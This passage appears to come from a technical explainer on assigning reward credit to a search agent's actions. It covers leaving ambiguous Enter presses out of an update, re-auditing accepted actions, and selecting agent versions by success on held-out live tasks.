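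A test that can return "uncertain" can avoid some errors of both kinds. In the search example, leaving the two presses of Enter out of the group would give each icon click +1.41 and each advert click −0.71, and Enter would get no update. This wastes some attempts, but it is safer than guessing. The team should also repeat the audit on new samples of accepted actions as training proceeds, and choose which version of the agent to keep by its success on live tasks that are not used in the reward.
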